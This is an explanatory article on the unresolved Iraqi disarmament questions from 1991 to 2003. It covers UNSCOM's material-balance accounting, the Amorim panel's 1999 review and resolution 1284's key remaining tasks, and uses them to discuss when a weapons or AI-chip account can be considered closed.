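# Iraq's unresolved disarmament issues, 1999 to 2003, and when a weapons account or a chip account counts as settled

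## What Iraq had to account for and why the figures did not close

Iraq's unresolved disarmament issues are the questions that United Nations (UN) inspectors could not settle about the chemical, biological, nuclear and long-range missile programmes Iraq ran before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and found and destroyed a great deal, but when they left they still lacked proof of what had happened to some of what Iraq had made or imported. Between January 1999 and March 2003, the UN compiled formal lists of these open questions. The last list is dated 6 March 2003, two weeks before a US-led coalition invaded Iraq.

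An open question on such a list may reflect a hidden shell, a shell that soldiers fired in the 1980s without recording it, or a mistake in a declaration, and arithmetic alone cannot establish which of these is true. Someone has to decide how much proof is enough to settle the account. A closure criterion is a stated test for making that decision. Governments that agreed to limit and count AI chips would need one too.

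### The obligations and the sanctions condition

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN imposed an embargo on nearly all Iraqi trade. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire that followed the war. Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all its chemical and biological weapons, the agents that fill them, their components and the plants that made them. The same applied to ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to hand over nuclear material usable in weapons to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all these items. It also had to promise never to rebuild, and inspectors would check that promise through long-term inspection, known as ongoing monitoring.

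The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which forwarded an UNSCOM report on disarmament to the Council, describes a three-step process in which Iraq would disclose everything, UNSCOM would verify the disclosure, and supervised destruction would follow.

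Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, Iraq's reward for disarming was an end to the ban on buying its goods, above all oil. The ban would "have no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and had agreed that Iraq "has completed all actions contemplated" by the weapons paragraphs, 8 to 13. Paragraph 21 set a looser rule for the ban on selling goods to Iraq, which the Council would review every sixty days in light of Iraq's general conduct.

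Paragraph 22 required Iraq to complete "all actions" but specified no quantity or margin of error. The Security Council, a political body, decided whether Iraq had done so, and any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. UNSCOM had to work out the technical meaning for itself. According to UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), the inspectors needed to be satisfied that the banned items were gone, that they had as complete a picture as possible of the past programmes, and that monitoring was running. The phrase "as complete as possible" left room for interpretation. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by the commission that replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, traces much of the later controversy to the lack of specifics in resolution 687.

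The promise of sanctions relief also lost credibility. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States opposed lifting the sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, notes that this contradicted the resolution and in effect removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate.

Iraq bore the burden of proof. In August 1998 it tried to shift that burden to UNSCOM, arguing that UNSCOM had to declare Iraq in compliance unless it could show that Iraq still held banned items. UNSCOM refused, saying that Iraq controlled access to the most basic information. That is a good reason to make the declaring state produce the evidence, but the requirement also left Iraq trying to prove a negative, which UNMOVIC later called "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

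### The material balance

UNSCOM's main tool for testing a declaration was the material balance, a comparison of everything Iraq had acquired or produced with everything it had used, lost, destroyed or still held. The residual is the quantity left over after the inspectors have subtracted every entry they accept:

Residual = imports + production − use − losses − accepted destruction − stock on hand

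Suppose a country declares 500 artillery shells it imported and 300 it made itself. It reports that it fired 450 in a war, lost 50 to bombing, destroyed 240 and still holds 60. Both sides of the account total 800, so the balance closes. The table below shows what happens to the balance when new evidence corrects one entry at a time, and then all of them.

| Version of the account | Imports | Production | Use | Losses | Accepted destruction | Stock on hand | Residual |
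|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's declaration | 500 | 300 | 450 | 50 | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| Supplier's invoices show 520 imports | 520 | 300 | 450 | 50 | 240 | 60 | 20 |
| Firing logs show 390 shells used | 500 | 300 | 390 | 50 | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| Inspectors find remnants of only 200 shells | 500 | 300 | 450 | 50 | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| All three corrections | 520 | 300 | 390 | 50 | 200 | 60 | 120 |

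An error in any term changes the residual by the same amount, so a given percentage error matters most in the largest terms. In this example, a 5 per cent error in wartime use changes the residual by 22 or 23 shells, more than a third of the stock that the country still holds. Wartime use was also a large term in Iraq's chemical account. In a text that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, UNSCOM reported Iraq's claim to have consumed more than half of its chemical weapons in the 1980s.

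A residual can remain even when no stockpile is hidden. In the fourth row, the country may well have destroyed all 240 shells, 40 of them so thoroughly that nothing recognisable survived. The residual can also be zero when shells are hidden, as it would be if the country destroyed 200, hid 40 and persuaded the inspectors that it had destroyed all 240. UNSCOM warned in January 1999 that many of the figures in its own tables started from totals that Iraq had declared and that the inspectors had not always been able to verify.

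### Declarations, destruction and missing records

Iraq's declarations were incomplete from the start. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the first, on 18 April 1991, covered 53 long-range missiles and some chemical weapons, and denied any biological weapons programme. On 19 March 1992, Iraq declared another 89 missiles and more chemical weapons. On those figures, the first declaration had left out 63 per cent of the missiles (89 of 142). The Center for Nonproliferation Studies says that overall Iraq held back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

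By then the Council had demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure", the formal declaration of a weapons programme that Iraq had to make and inspectors had to verify. By September 1997 Iraq had submitted five for its biological programme alone. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) describes how Iraq's declarations about the nerve agent VX changed. In 1991 Iraq declared laboratory research. In 1996, after UNSCOM had uncovered evidence of much broader work, Iraq declared 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of key precursors, the chemicals from which a plant makes the agent. Each such revision changes the production term, so inspectors have to recalculate whatever depends on it.

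The second cause was that Iraq unilaterally destroyed banned items in 1991, without the international supervision that the UN required. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) reports Iraq's account that Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of the weapons programmes, ordered the destruction in early July 1991. Iraq said it destroyed filled bombs and warheads, bulk agents, precursors, missiles and launchers that summer. It explained that it had kept weapons for about two months because it feared for its existence, and had then destroyed items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". It denied intending to mislead.

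Inspectors came to a harsher view, and one episode in particular supports it. Iraq declared in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 missiles on its own. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) puts the true number at 83. UNSCOM judged that Iraq had inflated the figure to cover undeclared tests and its own production of engines for Scud-type missiles. The six invented entries under destruction made the totals balance, producing a false zero like the one in the shell example.

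Even when a country honestly destroys its weapons, its account of the quantities will have a gap if no outsider watches. Inspectors can dig up and identify the engine of a wrecked missile, but a liquid poured into the ground leaves very little to count. UNMOVIC said UNSCOM had found it hardest to establish the quantities of agents, precursors and missile fuel. In the spring of 1995 inspectors took samples where Iraq had buried one VX precursor. They found the pure chemical, in pits whose size was consistent "in general terms" with the declared quantity. Such evidence can support the claim that Iraq buried the chemical there, but it cannot establish how many tonnes were buried.

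The third cause was the absence of records that might have filled the gap. Iraq maintained that it had ordered the destruction of all documents on the programmes in 1991. UNSCOM never obtained evidence of such an order and did not believe that a state would destroy every trace of research worth billions of dollars. In 1995 Iraq admitted that a "high authority" had told site directors to pack up their important papers and hand them to the security services. Wartime bombing added to the difficulty by destroying many thousands of chemical bombs and rockets, along with the main chemical plants. UNSCOM conceded in June 1995 that a verified accounting of every element was "beyond the realm of possibility". The admission was awkward because UNSCOM was working towards paragraph 22, which required "all actions".

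### The disclosures of August 1995

That same June report was mostly favourable to Iraq. UNSCOM told the Council that it had essentially completed the missile account and had a good overall picture of the chemical programme. It judged the remaining uncertainties too small to change the assessment that Iraq had taken the substantive steps required in those two areas, and it was confident that Iraq no longer had any significant banned missile or chemical capability. Only work on the biological programme remained blocked. Iraq still threatened to end cooperation unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

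On 1 July Iraq admitted an offensive biological programme but denied putting any agent into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamal left Baghdad for Jordan. Within ten days Iraq had dropped its ultimatum and withdrawn its biological declaration of 4 August. It now acknowledged filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and blamed Kamal for the concealment. On 20 August Iraqi officials directed the inspectors to a farm that they said had belonged to Kamal. A locked chicken house there held boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents, along with microfiches, videotapes and some banned missile components.

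The June conclusions on missiles and chemical weapons no longer held. Iraq now admitted that it had built Scud-type engines itself, so the missile balance lacked a reliable production figure. Iraq had also previously counted the bombs and warheads it now declared as biological among its chemical weapons, and reclassifying them invalidated the totals for chemical munitions. UNSCOM also concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale, and it could no longer rule out that Iraq had VX stocks.

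How much of this concerned weapons that still existed is a separate question. The farm yielded papers and components, and Kamal denied that any weapons remained. In an interview in Amman on 22 August, recorded in UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, he said he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons and that the biological weapons and missiles were gone too. He said that blueprints and moulds survived and that the Special Guards had hidden two launchers. Kamal had broken with the regime and had little obvious reason to protect it, but his memory was imperfect and his testimony could not replace a count. He doubted that Iraq had ever flight-tested chemical warheads, and within weeks Iraq admitted to three such tests.

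UNSCOM later attributed the failed conclusions to its habit of accepting Iraqi declarations at face value. Those declarations had misled it for four years, even while its monitoring was in place. From then on it looked for physical remains and original documents, investigated the concealment itself and re-examined the unilateral destruction in detail. The change was reasonable, and the new papers helped. UNSCOM (1995) reported in December that Iraq's admissions had greatly expedited its work. But the change also meant that every entry in the balance needed stronger evidence. A statement that UNSCOM might have accepted in June 1995 now had to be supported by a document or an excavation, and for some of what Iraq had destroyed in 1991 neither was available.

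### From the ceasefire to the war

Iraq submitted new disclosures in 1996 and 1997, which UNSCOM checked over the following years amid repeated disputes over access to sites. Cooperation broke down in the second half of 1998. On 16 December, 120 inspectors withdrew from Iraq (IPS, *New Threat of Air Strikes on Iraq*, 1998), and UNSCOM never returned.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | The Security Council adopts resolution 687; Iraq accepts it three days later |
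| 18 April 1991 | Iraq makes its first declaration |
| May and June 1991 | IAEA and UNSCOM inspections begin |
| Summer 1991 | Iraq secretly destroys weapons and materials without supervision |
| 19 March 1992 | Iraq admits to the undeclared weapons and their destruction |
| 20 June 1995 | UNSCOM reports near-complete missile and chemical accounts |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamal defects; Iraq hands over documents and revises its declarations |
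| 5 August 1998 | Iraq suspends cooperation with inspections |
| 16 December 1998 | Inspectors withdraw hours before US and British air strikes |
| January to March 1999 | UNSCOM reports its open issues; the Amorim panel, a UN expert group, reviews the state of disarmament |
| 17 December 1999 | The Council adopts resolution 1284, which replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC; Iraq rejects it |
| 16 September 2002 | Iraq agrees to readmit inspectors |
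| 27 November 2002 | Inspections resume |
| 6 March 2003 | UNMOVIC completes its working document on unresolved issues |
| 20 March 2003 | The US-led invasion begins |

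## The two lists of 1999: UNSCOM's priority issues and the Amorim panel

When UNSCOM reported to the Security Council on the open questions in January 1999, it had no inspectors left in Iraq and little prospect of sending any back. The report, which the United Nations circulated on 29 January, centred on a short list of priority issues that UNSCOM had selected in June 1998 as necessary conditions for an acceptable material balance. Two months later, a panel of experts led by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, reviewed much the same questions. The panel thought inspectors could return while the questions were still open, provided they monitored Iraq more intensively than before.

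### UNSCOM's reluctance to write a list

As late as April 1998, UNSCOM refused to give Iraq a finite list. It feared that Iraq would satisfy only the listed items and withhold "other relevant materials known to it but possibly not known to the Commission". The list would also have replaced the Council's resolutions as the standard of proof and shifted the job of establishing the basic facts from Iraq to the inspectors.

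Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998), in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, quoted that passage to Council members on 2 June as a sign that the inquiry would never end. The three were Iraq's foreign minister, a presidential adviser and a foreign ministry under-secretary. They said that UNSCOM had identified seven outstanding chemical issues in February 1997, and that after Iraq settled five of them, UNSCOM added the balances of production equipment and special munitions. They also said that UNSCOM's missile inquiry had moved from engines and launchers to warheads, then to propellant, and most recently to parts that Iraq had made itself.

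UNSCOM's fear was reasonable. Iraq had hidden whole programmes before, and an exhaustive list would have shown it what the inspectors had missed. But a government has little reason to hand over more documents if it cannot find out what would end the inquiry.

UNSCOM partly conceded two days later, on 4 June, when its chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, gave the Council an informal paper headed "Disarmament issues". He called it a "road map" and wanted to settle the "driving instructions" with Iraq, meaning how far to rely on technical meetings, inspections or documents, and how long the work would take (United Nations, 1998).

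Butler (1998) attached the paper to his *Letter dated 16 June 1998 from the Executive Chairman*, which also described Iraq's response. UNSCOM could report that Iraq had met the disarmament terms required under paragraph 22 only after Iraq had completed the listed tasks and UNSCOM had verified them. UNSCOM also had to be able to conclude that Iraq had stopped concealing its programmes. Butler assured Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, that the list contained the major outstanding issues and that UNSCOM had no "hidden agenda".

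Aziz did not accept the paper, but on 14 June he agreed to a schedule of work until 9 August that covered most of it. Iraq kept three matters out of the schedule: the extent of its VX production, the fate of its missile propellant, and its concealment of the programmes.

### The argument over who must prove what

The joint work that summer produced uneven results. Butler (1998), in *Letter dated 5 August 1998 from the Executive Chairman*, reported that UNSCOM had accounted for nearly all the special warheads Iraq said it had destroyed on its own, and that new Iraqi documents on one type of aerial bomb were satisfactory. In the biological review, international experts could not verify any component of Iraq's balances for biological bombs, warheads, agents or growth media, and they recommended against further assessment until Iraq supplied something new.

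At talks in Baghdad on 3 August, Butler proposed another four to five weeks of meetings and inspections and asked to take up the matters that Iraq had kept off the schedule. Aziz refused both requests. He tried to shift the burden of proof by saying that Butler should either report at once that Iraq had no banned weapons or show Iraq any evidence to the contrary.

Aziz argued that the Council needed answers to only two questions to lift the oil embargo: whether Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction or long-range missiles, and whether it could still make them. He said the answer to both was no, and that the monitors could deal with the minor matters that remained. He accused UNSCOM of deliberately confusing major and minor issues to delay the end of sanctions.

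Al-Sahaf and colleagues had made the detailed case in June, treating some issues as resolved. They said several chief inspectors had told them that a zero balance for a major component, such as engines, would be enough to confirm Iraq's figures for other parts. In Iraq's view, engines, launchers and special warheads now balanced, yet UNSCOM went on to ask about conventional warheads. They called other issues irrelevant, such as the count of parts for Iraqi-made engines, because those engines had never met the specifications for an operational missile. They said any remaining issues could move to monitoring, which already covered the factories concerned. Iraq offered to clarify those issues under monitoring, but only after the Council had applied paragraph 22 and lifted the embargo.

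The Iraqi officials also held UNSCOM to its favourable report of June 1995, and did not accept Hussein Kamal's defection as a reason for demanding more. They pointed out that in June 1996, almost a year after the defection, the two sides had agreed a Joint Programme of Action that confined verification to a few fundamental areas. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of what UNSCOM was asking about in 1998 fell within those areas: the balance of weapons and their major components, the unilateral destruction, further documents, and the measures Iraq had used to hold items back.

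Butler replied that Iraq had no right to decide what was minor, and that he could not make "disarmament by declaration". The demand that he disclose his evidence raised the same problem as the finite list, because inspectors who disclose everything they know also reveal what they have missed.

Aziz's two questions were sensible under paragraph 22, but nobody could answer the first without some of the details he called trivial. UNSCOM could confirm the destruction of many known weapons, but it had much more trouble confirming how many Iraq had made. Without that total, it could not tell whether any were left. Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August and, as UNSCOM (1998) told the Council, would allow only monitoring to continue.

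### How UNSCOM ranked the open questions

UNSCOM chose the priority issues by first identifying weapons it could not account for. It set aside other matters, such as research, production capacity and procurement, although it had not fully verified those either. It understood that the Council wanted it to focus on selected important parts of the resolutions.

According to the United Nations text of January 1999, UNSCOM concentrated in the missile account, for example, on missiles, launchers, warheads and propellant. It was willing to treat the remaining ambiguities about guidance instruments and fuelling vehicles as secondary if the count of the key items was reliable.

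UNSCOM defined the status of the list with some care. Resolving the priority issues was necessary for an acceptable balance in each weapons area. It would not amount to a full accounting of everything that resolution 687 covered, though it would considerably increase UNSCOM's confidence. As an implication, the rule reads:

acceptable material balance ⇒ priority issues resolved

UNSCOM did not promise that resolving every issue on the list would be enough, and it called it an "open question" whether anyone would ever address the matters it had set aside. Iraq had been told what it must do and had Butler's assurance that he had no hidden agenda, but it still had no closure criterion.

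UNSCOM also meant to use the list as a test of Iraq's wider honesty. If Iraq resolved the priority issues, UNSCOM could more easily conclude that the other gaps were less important. If it could not, those gaps would point to "more ominous explanations" and matter more. This reasoning is sound up to a point, since a convincing account of missing weapons gives some reason to trust the rest of a government's declaration. But Iraq knew which issues were on the list and, by UNSCOM's own argument of April 1998, could have resolved those while keeping quiet about others. A failure would also have been ambiguous, because Iraq might have been hiding shells or might have destroyed the proof that it no longer had them.

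Another weakness was that UNSCOM relied on totals Iraq had declared. Suppose the country in the earlier shell example had made 400 shells but declared only 300. Every other entry could be true and the residual could still be zero, yet the account would omit 100 shells.

Only evidence from outside the declaration can reveal an omission like that. For imported missiles, UNSCOM had delivery data and engine serial numbers from the supplier. For the R-400 aerial bomb, it asked Iraq to account for the parachute tail sections, because Iraq could not have built more bombs than it had tails. For the biological programme, it had no firm basis for either side of a balance, so it made the entire programme the priority issue and asked for a complete new disclosure.

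The table below follows the issues from UNSCOM's informal paper through to the questions that the Amorim panel recorded.

| Issue | UNSCOM's paper, June 1998 | Schedule agreed with Iraq, June 1998 | UNSCOM's priority issues, January 1999 | Amorim panel, March 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads, special and conventional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile propellant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
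| Iraqi-made missiles and their major parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of chemical munitions in the 1980s | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missing mustard shells and R-400 bombs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extent of VX production | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical production equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The biological programme as a whole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concealment | Yes, as a separate condition | No | No, but covered in an annex | No |
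| Nuclear documents, foreign help and proof of abandonment | No, an IAEA matter | No | No, an IAEA matter | Yes |

The list grew within seven months, as Iraq had complained it would, but the addition came from new evidence. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document on the wartime use of special munitions that contradicted Iraq's declarations, and Iraqi officials took it back from them.

### The Amorim panel's mandate and findings

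The Council created the panel on 30 January 1999, along with two others on humanitarian conditions in Iraq and on missing Kuwaitis and Kuwaiti property. UN Security Council (1999) set a deadline of 15 April for all three. The disarmament panel had to recommend how to re-establish an effective system of disarmament and monitoring in Iraq. Amorim, who presided over the Council that month, had framed the guiding question as whether inspectors could carry out the remaining disarmament tasks under a reinforced monitoring system.

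The panel's 20 members met for two sessions, in late February and late March. They included UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, and the UN's under-secretary-general for disarmament, Jayantha Dhanapala. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, counted 14 members from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and found the conclusions generally supportive of UNSCOM, which is unsurprising given that so many members were reviewing their own organisations' work. Iraq took no formal part but sent Amorim documents setting out its views.

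The panel's report, published in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), contained the finding that governments quoted most, that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", although important elements still had to be resolved. Good physical evidence supported much of this, since UNSCOM had supervised or certified the destruction of large quantities of weapons, chemicals and equipment. But whether the "bulk" was gone depended on the original total, and for chemical weapons, as the panel noted, that total was still Iraq's own figure.

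The questions in the last column of the table came from briefings by UNSCOM and IAEA experts. Amorim (1999), in *Note by the President of the Security Council*, wrote that the panel had not tried to agree on which issues remained or how much each one mattered. Its members disagreed on this, and he thought a consensus would have been very difficult to reach and unproductive for the panel's purpose. The panel's list is therefore largely UNSCOM's, with three nuclear questions added. The panel's original contribution was its reasoning about how to proceed while those questions remained open.

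### From impasse to acceptable uncertainty

The panel's reasoning started from the observation that further investigation had seemed to yield less and less in recent years. It recorded the suggestion that the inquiry might have reached a "point of impasse" under current procedures. Amorim added "whatever the causes" when he presented the report, but the causes matter. More questioning would achieve nothing if there was little left to find, or if Iraq had destroyed the proof in 1991. But if Iraq was withholding documents, as UNSCOM firmly believed, dropping the questions would reward it for doing so.

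The panel said that some uncertainty is inevitable when a country-wide inspection tries to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide, and that how much is acceptable "is a policy judgement". The IAEA had already used almost the same wording about its own work in Iraq. The panel also said that UNSCOM and the IAEA had both taken the pragmatic view that 100 per cent verification might be unattainable.

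This leaves the decision to governments. Inspectors can report that 50 shells are missing, and perhaps what the shells contained, but they cannot calculate whether 50 is too many. The panel proposed no threshold because it considered its mandate technical.

Amorim went further in his personal remarks to the Council on 7 April, saying that it might never be fully certain that Iraq had completed "all actions", as paragraph 22 required. He suggested that paragraph 21, which set a looser test, might give the Council enough flexibility to accept a certain level of assurance, keep inspections running and substantially improve living conditions in Iraq. Under paragraph 21, the Council could ease sanctions without finding that the account had closed.

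The panel also saw an "inverse correlation" between the issues that Iraq resolved and the intrusiveness of the monitoring that would follow. UNSCOM had given an example in January, when it said that inspectors might need to visit ammunition bunkers and depots regularly if Iraq failed to account for its missing mustard shells. So Iraq could earn lighter inspections by producing better evidence, one issue at a time. The panel did not say how much lighter they would be, and fewer depot visits were a modest reward for a country under an oil embargo.

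### Monitoring as compensation for uncertainty

UNSCOM had designed its earlier monitoring on the assumption that Iraq would fully disclose its past programmes and that separate disarmament teams would dispose of whatever remained, so the monitors were not meant to look for old weapons. They would then start from a verified baseline, a confirmed record of what Iraq had acquired and achieved in each weapons area. They concentrated on declared sites, and their database eventually listed more than 300 of them.

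For missiles, the monitors relied on about 50 "check points", stages that a critical component has to pass through before anyone can assemble a missile. One was the machine that forms sections of an engine's combustion chamber. The monitors could count parts at such a point to estimate how many complete missiles Iraq had built or could build. Cameras watched most of these points continuously.

Under the panel's reinforced monitoring, inspectors would draw up new baselines from what they already knew, gaps included, instead of continuing to wait for a verified one. They would also assume that Iraq had the expertise to make weapons from any relevant material or technology it had kept or might obtain. To deal with the possible consequences of uncertainty, the panel wanted them to identify "critical milestones" at which they could detect any resumption of banned work. It did not list these milestones,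 but they might have resembled UNSCOM's check points.

Inspectors would also visit military sites regularly and keep the right to investigate any aspect of the past programmes. An unresolved issue would therefore remain open after it moved into monitoring. The panel saw no need for new legal powers. In the panel's view, the 1991 monitoring plan already gave inspectors the powers they needed, and UNSCOM had never used the plan to its full potential.

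UNSCOM was less confident about the exchange. In January it accepted that it might have to monitor "under the shadow of Iraq possibly retaining prohibited materials", and that the existing plan allowed for more rigorous methods. But it expected unresolved issues to lower confidence in the monitoring system even after it added measures to offset them.

It also projected higher costs. UNSCOM's budget had been about $35 million a year, but governments had paid the salaries of most of the staff they lent. It estimated that salaries, travel, operations and air transport would cost more than $75 million a year, not counting surveillance flights. It called for over 350 long-term staff, up from just over 200.

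How well monitoring can make up for a gap depends on what must still be done to the missing item before it can be used as a weapon. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret plant, which has to take in chemicals, employ people and run machines. If each month's chance is independent, the chance of noticing the plant within two years is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92 per cent. UNSCOM had relied on similar reasoning when it assumed that the probability of detection would increase over time.

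A crate of filled shells in a sealed bunker needs no deliveries and makes no noise. If inspectors never visit the bunker, they have no chance of finding the crate, however many years they spend inspecting other sites. A visit also fails if the owners learn of it in time to move the crate. Such warning was a practical worry in Iraq. According to UNSCOM, the authorities had worked hard to predict inspections and seemed to have succeeded for certain places and periods.

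The next table applies the same test to the kinds of gap that UNSCOM had left open.

| What is missing | What Iraq would still have to do | What monitoring can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers and know-how | Obtain plant and materials, then produce | Good cover: assume that the knowledge survives, and watch factories and imports |
| Chemical production equipment | Install it, supply it with chemicals and run it | Fairly good cover, weaker if the site is unknown |
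| Missile parts | Make or find the other parts, assemble and test | Good cover at check points and test stands |
| Filled mustard shells | Move them to a gun | Little beyond searching depots |
| Biological agents | Fill and deliver them, or grow more in a small facility | Weak cover for both stocks and new production |

The biological row is weak because, according to UNSCOM, small sites with simple equipment can produce these agents and give inspectors few signs to look for. Mustard shells are difficult because inspectors could not rely on the agent decaying. Iraq argued that it would have decayed long ago, but shells that UNSCOM recovered in 1997 and 1998 still held mustard of high purity.

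Monitoring can find a finished stock only if inspectors search in the right place. Routine depot visits would not have found the boxes of documents on Hussein Kamal's farm, which inspectors reached in 1995 only because Iraqi officials sent them there. Monitoring can still make a hidden stock less useful, since the owner would struggle to replace, enlarge or test it without being detected. But it cannot reveal how big the stock is. The Council would still need the material balance for that, with an unaccounted-for quantity small enough that governments could tolerate the possibility that all of it existed.

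The panel answered such doubts well by pointing out that nobody was monitoring anything in March 1999. It warned that the absence of inspectors had "exponentially increased" the risk of losing the assurance already achieved, and that re-establishing the baseline would be hard. Reinforced monitoring fell uncomfortably short of a complete account, but it was a large improvement on an empty inspection centre in Baghdad, though only if Iraq let the inspectors in. The panel left it to the UN Security Council to decide how to obtain Iraq's consent.

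### How the Council and Iraq received the report

The panel wrote that its proposed system of reinforced monitoring would be "if anything, more intrusive than the one so far practiced". IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) mistakenly presented the proposal as a case for less intrusive inspections.

Washington was pleased with the report's support for intrusive monitoring. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said on 29 March that the report recognised both the outstanding disarmament issues and the need for such monitoring, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Disarmament Panel Makes Recommendations on Iraq* (1999). An administration statement in the American Presidency Project archive went further, saying that the panel had confirmed UNSCOM's findings that Iraq had failed to comply. The panel had acknowledged open issues, but Amorim told the Council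 that the panel had no mandate to make a political assessment of compliance.

IPS's *UN Still Divided Over Iraq* (1999) reported that Russia and France drew the opposite lesson and used Amorim's briefing to renew their calls for an end to sanctions. Butler did not attend because he had not been invited. Most diplomats took this as a sign of Russian anger over his December report on Iraqi cooperation, which had preceded the American and British air strikes. Reports that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for spying had damaged the commission further. The panel had responded by recommending that future inspectors receive information from intelligence agencies but give none back.

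On 15 April the split produced two rival draft resolutions. Britain and the Netherlands, with American support, proposed a new inspection agency and wanted sanctions to stay fully in place until it could certify that Iraq was essentially free of banned weapons, so open questions could still delay relief. Russia, with Chinese and French support, wanted to lift sanctions as soon as reinforced monitoring was running. The panel had called the amount of acceptable uncertainty a policy judgement, and the Council's permanent members disagreed about it.

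Iraq rejected the report. Its UN ambassador, Saeed Hasan, said on 31 March that Iraq might accept a lifting of sanctions but not a transfer of disarmament issues to monitoring, because, he said, it had already met every requirement. In a 24-page memorandum of 8 April, Iraq called the new approach practically the old procedures under a new name and demanded an immediate and unconditional end to sanctions, Disarmament Diplomacy reported.

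IPS found this ironic, because Baghdad had been pressing for a move to monitoring only months before. But Iraq had wanted the open questions moved to monitoring after the embargo ended, and the panel proposed the move without sanctions relief. Amorim conceded that the panel had not designed reinforced monitoring to entice Iraq and that the Council would have to look elsewhere for inducements. On 16 April, Peter Burleigh said that the United States was not prepared to offer inducements in exchange for the inspectors' return.

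## Resolution 1284 and UNMOVIC's list of March 2003

The Security Council argued for another eight months over the questions the Amorim panel had left to it. On 17 December 1999 it adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and gave the unresolved disarmament issues a legal status. The inspectors would propose a list of "key remaining disarmament tasks", the Council would approve it, and Iraq's work on the tasks would count towards relief from sanctions.

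### The tasks and the test for suspending sanctions

Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA 60 days from the start of their work in Iraq to each draw up a work programme. The programmes had to cover both the reinforced monitoring that the Amorim panel had recommended and the key remaining disarmament tasks. The requirements for Iraq under each task had to be "clearly defined and precise". Resolution 687 had not been so specific. But the older resolutions remained "the governing standard of Iraqi compliance", so the tasks would be selected from Iraq's existing obligations and would not replace them.

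The resolution also introduced a reward short of lifting the sanctions, which was to suspend them. Paragraphs 33 to 36 set out the steps:

1. UNMOVIC and the IAEA both report that reinforced monitoring is fully operational.
2. For 120 days after the Council has received both reports, Iraq cooperates "in all respects", in particular in fulfilling the work programmes.
3. Both agencies report that Iraq has done so. UNMOVIC's chairman has to base this assessment partly on "the progress made in completing the tasks".
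4. The Council approves financial and other controls to keep Iraq from acquiring banned items.
5. The Council suspends the bans on Iraqi exports and on civilian sales to Iraq for 120 days, and has to decide again each time that period runs out.

Even after the first four steps, the Council had only expressed its "intention" to take the fifth. A suspension would end on the fifth working day after either agency reported that Iraq was not cooperating, or was acquiring banned items, unless the Council decided otherwise. Any permanent member could therefore veto a suspension, its renewal, or an attempt to continue it after such a report. This protected governments that expected Iraq to cheat, but it made the offer less valuable to Iraq. Malaysia's ambassador complained that Iraq could not plan the rebuilding of its economy without some certainty that the Council would renew a suspension.

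It was also unclear how much Iraq would gain from a suspension of sanctions. The resolution immediately removed the ceiling on Iraq's oil exports, but the UN kept control of the revenue. Any further gain depended on financial controls that the Council had yet to design. The French ambassador, Alain Dejammet, called these controls an unknown factor, since Iraq was to readmit the inspectors without knowing what arrangements would follow. Peter Burleigh, speaking for the United States, said that the UN would continue to oversee Iraq's trade and that the Council would not give Saddam Hussein control of the money.

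### Progress or completion

Eleven members voted for the resolution and none against. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *4084th Meeting* (1999), shows that members mainly disagreed over how much of the list Iraq had to finish before the Council suspended sanctions.

Sergey Lavrov, for Russia, said that earlier drafts would have let some members demand virtually full completion of the key tasks and then postpone the suspension of sanctions endlessly. He thought the sponsors had fixed this by requiring only progress on the tasks. They had also dropped a demand for "full cooperation", a phrase Russia considered dangerous because the air strikes of December 1998 had followed UNSCOM's finding that Iraq had not fully cooperated. The final text uses "cooperated in all respects", which is hard to distinguish from full cooperation.

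Dejammet argued that the Council should judge Iraq's cooperation by its progress on the tasks, and use that cooperation as the test for suspending sanctions. Once Iraq had completed the work programme, he said, the Council should lift the sanctions outright. He thought it made no sense to require the same thing for a partial, temporary suspension as for a permanent lifting. He abstained because the text did not state this.

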